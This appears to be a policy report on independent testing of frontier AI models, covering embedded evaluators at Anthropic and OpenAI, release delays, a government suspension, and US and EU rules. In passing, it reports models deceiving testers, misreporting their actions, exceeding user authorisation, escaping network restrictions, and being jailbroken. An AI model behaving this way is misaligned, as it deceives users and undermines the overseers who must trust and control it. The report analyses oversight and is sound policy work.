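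METR had 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, to study the speed of research at Anthropic. Anthropic says this work is separate from its embedded programme, but METR had similar access, including data on unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure of that number.

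METR's estimate of the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 times reported in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5. METR said this was because it had included newer models that had not yet been released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR could also judge which internal evidence deserved little weight. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

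METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This is probably the best argument for inside access so far, because no one with only the public report could have made the comparison.

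But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

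McCandlish has a point, because if faster progress is the danger, publishing instructions for it would make the danger worse. Anthropic also let METR publish a criticism of its risk report in the same month that it planned to sell shares to the public. But this wasn't a very hard test of METR's freedom, since investors may well see faster progress as good news. A harder test would be whether METR could publish a finding that Anthropic had broken its own safety rules.

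### Narrow questions and approved staff

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's four assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She said none of them has access to OpenAI's internal Slack (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

METR's agreement illustrates the narrow scope. METR can set its own priorities when it searches for misbehaviour, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. He points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, but he still welcomes the agreements as a first step.

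A narrow question can be reasonable. Apollo's claims are specific enough for evidence to count against them, and a team of six couldn't investigate everything at OpenAI in four months. But if the company chooses the questions, it can steer evaluators away from its weakest areas without hiding any documents.

The limits on staff contact are harder to defend. Apollo may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

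Suppose that a company has 500 technical employees, five of them know about a serious problem, and the company approves 20 for interviews. If it picked the 20 at random, the chance that none of the five is among them would be:

(480 × 479 × 478 × 477 × 476) / (500 × 499 × 498 × 497 × 496) ≈ 81%

Even a company with nothing to hide would usually leave out all five people who knew. The evaluators could ask to speak to one of them, but only if they had some idea whom to ask. If staff could approach the evaluators freely, it would take only one worried employee to alert them.

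OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI also has legitimate reasons to control conversations, since an engineer may mention a trade secret without noticing or describe a rumour as fact. Requiring confirmation before publication protects against the rumour, but OpenAI could require it without deciding which employees may talk to assessors.

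The fear of leaks is reasonable too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but an evaluator with access to unreleased models would be a far more valuable target.

Anthropic faces the same risk but encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, except in a few closed categories. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR's team is bound by confidentiality agreements and separated from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material. If this arrangement goes a year without a serious leak, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that security requires a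 list of approved staff.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, a month after Altman's pledge, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, citing their handling of sensitive information. Two of them linked the dismissals to their contact with external evaluators. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

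Another, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had promised employee-like access, and "nobody had a good answer". After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retreat from quietly.

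Both explanations could be true. Someone who works closely with outside investigators has more chances than most employees to share something they shouldn't, and may also be more inclined to. Without knowing what the researchers shared and what rules applied to them, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable policy or punished people for being too helpful.

The effect on other employees may be much the same in either case. An engineer who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs over shared information has a strong reason to tell an embedded evaluator as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear with a written rule on what staff may tell evaluators and a promise not to punish anyone who follows it. The open letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but employees probably need the same protection, because they have more to lose.

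### Which problems does embedding solve?

Embedding evaluators helps most with the shortage of time. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI come to 30 business days, and Apollo's four months to more than 80, compared with the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. An embedded evaluator that found its experiments no longer fit a new model, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6, would have time to develop better ones.

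Working inside the company also makes it easier to follow a model from one version to the next. An evaluator with access to several checkpoints can see whether a behaviour appeared late in training and doesn't have to take the company's word that the final version is nearly identical to the tested one. Evaluators can also look for dangers that arise before release, including those in experimental models the company never intends to sell. Under the current agreements, however, OpenAI's assessors see only selected models and periods, so they could still miss an incident like the one in July.

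Embedding evaluators in the company helps less with evaluation awareness. Records of the model's real work avoid the problem, but they only show what the model did in situations that came up. To learn how it would behave in a rare and dangerous situation, evaluators still have to build a test, which the model may recognise.

More material also doesn't help evaluators who can't get through it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI company, because employee-level access gives them as many documents to review as employees have. He notes in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. METR's team can concentrate on the largest risks, but an evaluator that reports finding no problem should also report how much of the material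 it reviewed.

### Who pays, and who can send the evaluators home?

METR accepts no payment for assessing risks. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments from the previous six months. It therefore doesn't depend on AI companies for cash, but they do give it free use of their models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, also question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

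Accenture has a more direct conflict. Anthropic funds its evaluation work, and under an earlier agreement the two companies planned to invest together in a centre that designs products for Accenture's clients using Claude. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. This arrangement seems plainly incompatible with the letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company. Accenture's knowledge of how large firms use AI is useful, and its tests may be competent, but its favourable findings deserve less weight than METR's.

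Anthropic says the urgency of the work justifies paying Accenture, but that in the long run the money should come from governments or a pooled fund. Donations alone may not be enough. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or at least $400 million a year combined, which few nonprofits could match.

With a pooled fund, each developer would contribute a fixed amount and an independent board would choose the evaluators. No company could then cut an evaluator's budget after a bad report. But a company could still refuse to renew the evaluator's access, which matters because a specialist in frontier models has only a few companies to study.

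Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the bank examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that an examiner works for a regulator with legal powers over the bank and can't be sent away by the bank, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR has already acknowledged that its need for good relations with AI companies affected smaller decisions in its Frontier Risk Report. Sharing an office with Anthropic's staff for months could increase that pressure. People who work together every day also often come to share assumptions, even when nobody intends to influence anyone.

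Rotating the evaluators' staff would help, as would a second organisation that examines the same evidence and can publish its disagreements. OpenAI has chosen four organisations, but it gave them mostly different questions, so they will have few chances to catch each other's mistakes. Neither remedy would stop a company from ending an arrangement it no longer likes. Preventing that would take either a fixed-term contract that requires the company to explain publicly if it ends the arrangement early, or a law that gives evaluators a right of access.

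## Can test results delay or stop a release?

A test makes a model safer only if a bad result can change what the company does, even when the evaluator has months of access and full freedom to publish. Several results changed companies' plans in 2026, and most came from the companies' own tests. In the one case where a government forced a model off the market, the evidence came from another company's researchers, three days after launch.

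### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded from a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. On August 7, it announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its safety framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

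OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown on August 18. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra, but later described the two-week pause as a response to the break-in. The break-in therefore probably did more to stop training than any evaluation did.

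On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. A model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and building working attacks on them without human help. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so staff built a new set from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

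OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. It had decided that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, and it limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. In jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol, and OpenAI relied on filters and monitors as further protection. The Critical rating led to stronger safeguards and narrower access, as the framework asks, but the framework doesn't forbid selling a Critical model. In November, OpenAI released another Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

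OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it didn't give the original launch date. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tests delayed Astra by days or months.

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that test results can stop a release. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

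Shelving the model was a setback for OpenAI, which had meant to put it into ChatGPT and its coding product and was about to hold its developer conference. But it would have been a bigger setback for a company with nothing else to sell. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, and OpenAI plans to train the shelved model further for use in later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

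Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed releasing a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

### Why the US government suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The same day, it released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. On June 12, the US government banned foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

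According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found in tests that many weaker models could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

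If Anthropic is right, the suspension barely limited what attackers could do. Anthropic has an interest in describing the jailbreak as minor, but its claim is specific enough for others to check on public models. The company also reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff had also spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak. One narrow jailbreak found after launch had more effect than all this testing, because a government with the power to act considered it serious.

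The government's letter didn't detail its security concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of this kind of export control. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work.

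A shared scale for jailbreaks might have prevented much of the confusion. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. A government could still act despite a low score, but it would have to explain why.

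While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI probably found the request hard to refuse after the government had restricted Anthropic's model.

| Model | What happened | Evidence behind the decision | Who produced it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
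| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI slowed work on it, then released it with limits | Cyber capability tests | OpenAI, with expert assessments |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved it | Tests of honesty and of staying within authorised limits | OpenAI |
| Meta's Muse | Meta delayed it | Safety and security concerns | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic withdrew it for 18 days under a government order | One jailbreak | Amazon researchers |
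| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI first released it only to approved customers | Not stated | Not stated |

No independent evaluator's finding was clearly decisive in any of these cases. Outsiders' results may still have influenced some of them privately.

### Warnings that nobody hears about

These cases show that companies sometimes act on bad results, but not how often. If one company delays 3 launches in a year after 4 serious warnings, and another delays 3 after 30, the public sees the same number of delays even though the first acted on 75% of its warnings and the second on 10%.

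To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know which warnings the companies overruled, and those warnings rarely become public. A company has reason to announce a delay, because delaying looks responsible and a warning about dangerous abilities advertises how powerful the product is, but it has no such reason to announce that it released a model against its own experts' advice. An outside evaluator may know about an overruled warning but often needs permission to publish, as Apollo Research did for its warning about Claude Opus 4.

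The reasons companies give for a delay are also hard to check. A company might cite safety when the product wasn't ready anyway, or call a safety problem a technical one.

OpenAI could fix part of this fairly easily by publishing each year how many times its Safety Advisory Group advised against a release or asked for more safeguards, and how often the leadership agreed. This would not reveal trade secrets or help attackers.

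OpenAI's newer process might make such a record easier to keep. Its November statement describes "safety cases", structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI accepts that safety cases slow releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the statement. The same report describes an 11-day halt to training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models after one of them got past network restrictions on September 20. OpenAI has also built a "control room" that makes a decision to stop much easier to carry out, because it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of someone ordering it.

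### When a competitor doesn't wait

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

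In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Transformer reported.

OpenAI's clause applies only after a competitor releases a dangerous model, which outsiders can partly check, while Anthropic's exception depends only on how close its competitors are. When several companies release similar models within weeks of each other, few of them will have a significant lead, so a pledge that applies only to the leader will rarely bind anyone. But Anthropic is frank about what a company under competitive pressure would probably do anyway. OpenAI's written conditions are stricter, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

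The argument for such clauses is that if a careful company pauses and a careless competitor doesn't, the danger arrives anyway, and the careful company loses customers, researchers and influence over the rules.

The strength of this argument depends on the danger. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever model gives it most easily. If an unprotected model is already available, a second one of equal ability adds fairly little risk, although it makes cutting criminals off harder.

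Accidents are different, because each company's model can escape or attack someone on its own. If two companies each run a 5% risk of a serious accident, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is:

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

If one company pauses, the risk falls to 5%, even though the other carries on. A competitor's recklessness is therefore a poor excuse for accepting a higher risk of accidents. But the pause might also bring the competitor more customers and money. If these let it build a more dangerous model and its own risk doubles to 10%, the pause has not reduced the overall risk. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely this is, and nobody has good figures.

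A company could respect both points by limiting its clause to misuse and keeping its rules on accidents fixed. OpenAI's clause, as the company announced it, doesn't distinguish between misuse and accidents. It also risks a downward spiral in which each company cites another's weaker safeguards to justify weakening its own. The clause requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the competitor, which slows the spiral but doesn't stop it.

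OpenAI didn't cite the clause in its August and September announcements about Astra. It slowed down while its competitors were free to carry on, which is modest evidence that a company can withstand a short pause.

### What public authorities can require

A law that applied the same rule to every competitor would remove much of the argument for these clauses. But as of autumn 2026, no law required developers to have outsiders test their models before release, according to NPR.

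| Rule or agreement | Testing before release | Who tests | Power over the launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Required for models with systemic risk | The developer; outside testing is only a recommendation | No approval needed; the Commission can later demand limits or withdrawal |
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary | CAISI | None |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Federal agencies | None |
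| White House accord | A voluntary pledge to monitor capabilities and behaviour | The developer, with an outside auditor or evaluator for its safety practices | None |
| California's SB 53 | The developer assesses catastrophic risks and publishes a summary | The developer | No approval needed |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | The developer | No approval needed |
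| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | No outside test of each model | A yearly auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework | No approval needed |

The EU has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models itself, fining developers, and requiring them to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers mostly help after a launch, because developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model. The threat of a fine or withdrawal may still make them more careful beforehand.

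CAISI has more experience with unreleased models. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, adding to its earlier work with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026), CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and companies fixed vulnerabilities it found. This testing therefore improves some models, but a company can ignore the findings.

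An executive order of June 2 invites developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Thirty days include at least 20 weekdays, so a developer that used the full period would give the government about as much time as is appropriate under the EU's Code. But developers can give the government less time or choose not to take part.

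The White House accord of September 29 is also voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions. They also pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. A company could keep the second pledge even if the audit finished months after a launch.

The state laws mostly require disclosure. In California, a large developer must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that covers how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can disclose that and still release the model. Khan (2026), of the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the three state laws use different definitions, thresholds and reporting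 formats. OpenAI, however, has described them as sharing common requirements.

The Fable 5 case shows that a government can stop a model even without a law written for that purpose. But export controls are poorly suited to safety. The order applied only to foreign nationals, so a company that could verify its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans. If a model is dangerous because it helps people attack computers, excluding foreigners leaves much of the danger in place.

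Courts could also delay or stop a release. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and later asked for a temporary order to stop the company from deploying new models without external safety verification, Asianet Newsable reported. If a judge granted the order, one state could impose a verification requirement that Congress has not.

### The bills in Congress

The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four other sponsors on July 23, 2026. It would require risk-management frameworks, model cards, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. A draft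 that Obernolte and Trahan published in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Under the bill, the government would license private organisations to verify whether developers have adequately reduced catastrophic risks. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model and supports the bill, likes that verifiers would compete and could improve their methods without a new law. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate in practice.

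If developers choose their own verifiers, competition could also reward lenient ones. Revoking a licence after a failure comes too late for the people it harmed. Even Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The bill would therefore give the government little control over an ordinary launch with worrying test results.

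Other proposals differ in what they would do about testing:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, also from July, would require certain developers to be able to shut their systems down, according to Benedetto and Lewis (2026), in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*. That would help after a bad result but wouldn't produce one.
- The Future of AI Innovation Act would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and develop voluntary standards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. At present, an administration could reorganise or close the centre without asking Congress.
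- Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles in October that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).
- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their own AI bill, as reported by Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

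Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

### A compulsory test with a deadline and no veto

OpenAI proposed a different design in June 2026, in which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but couldn't block the launch. The developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

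Khan concludes that OpenAI's version would bind companies only as far as CAISI could keep up. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes one team 20 business days, and the deadline is also 20 business days. With 220 business days a year, the two teams can complete 22 evaluations a year, which looks like enough if the industry releases 20 major models in that time.

But companies tend to launch models around the same time. If five companies submit models in the same week, the two teams can evaluate only two by the deadline, and the other three can go on sale without an evaluation. To cover all five, CAISI would need five teams, which would spend only about 36% of their time on evaluations (400 of 1,100 team-days). Congress might see this as waste, although the teams could use the rest of the year to build new tests.

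A deadline also gives developers a reason to be slow. A company that takes a week to provide a working version or answer questions about its training uses up a quarter of a 20-day period. The law could prevent this by starting the clock only when the evaluators have everything they need and stopping it whenever the developer replaces the model with a new version. OpenAI replaced a checkpoint during METR's work in November 2025, which shows that such changes can happen without bad intent.

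However, the deadline keeps an understaffed or politically motivated agency from holding up a launch indefinitely by never finishing its review. Carvao reports that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks". Carvao argues that pre-release review also needs legal limits, clear standards and a right of appeal, or it could gradually become a licensing system.

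The lack of a veto is more serious, but a test without one could still affect a launch. If CAISI published its main findings, customers and insurers could react. If a developer released a model despite a documented warning from CAISI and the model then caused the predicted harm, the warning would be powerful evidence in a lawsuit. OpenAI's blueprint supports liability for severe harm without a blanket exemption, though Khan notes that it states this only as a principle. The blueprint also links government purchases to its safety requirements, which matters to companies that want federal contracts.

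All of these pressures work best on a company with a lot to lose, and are weaker on one that is running out of money or expects a launch to put it far ahead. Lawsuits also come after the harm is done, and no damages a court could award would make up for a biological catastrophe.

The tests aren't good enough to support every decision to veto a release. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI systems' ability to improve themselves, and that the blueprint never defines "severe risk". Without a clear standard, an agency with a veto could repeat the Fable 5 case, in which customers lost access to a model for 18 days because of a jailbreak that may not have let attackers do anything new.

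This is a reason to limit a veto rather than reject it. Because tests give firmer evidence about capability than about behaviour, CAISI could be allowed to stop a launch for a fixed period when it has shown that a model can cause severe harm and that its safeguards fail. It would have to explain its decision in writing, compare the model with those already on sale, and let the developer appeal quickly. For weaker evidence, such as signs of deception in an artificial test, it could publish its concerns and leave the decision to the developer.

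Congress would also have to decide who does the testing. OpenAI's blueprint relies on CAISI for the evaluation before release and on private assessors for yearly audits, while the FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private verifiers. Khan suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier companies to cover. They would need model access and technical staff that the government mostly lacks. To address this, OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop its methods with the companies, which would be quicker but would give them a say in how the government evaluates them.

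If Congress cancels the state laws first and CAISI then takes years to develop its methods, developers would have fewer binding duties in the meantime than they have now. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state rule in force until CAISI is ready to apply the federal rule that replaces it.
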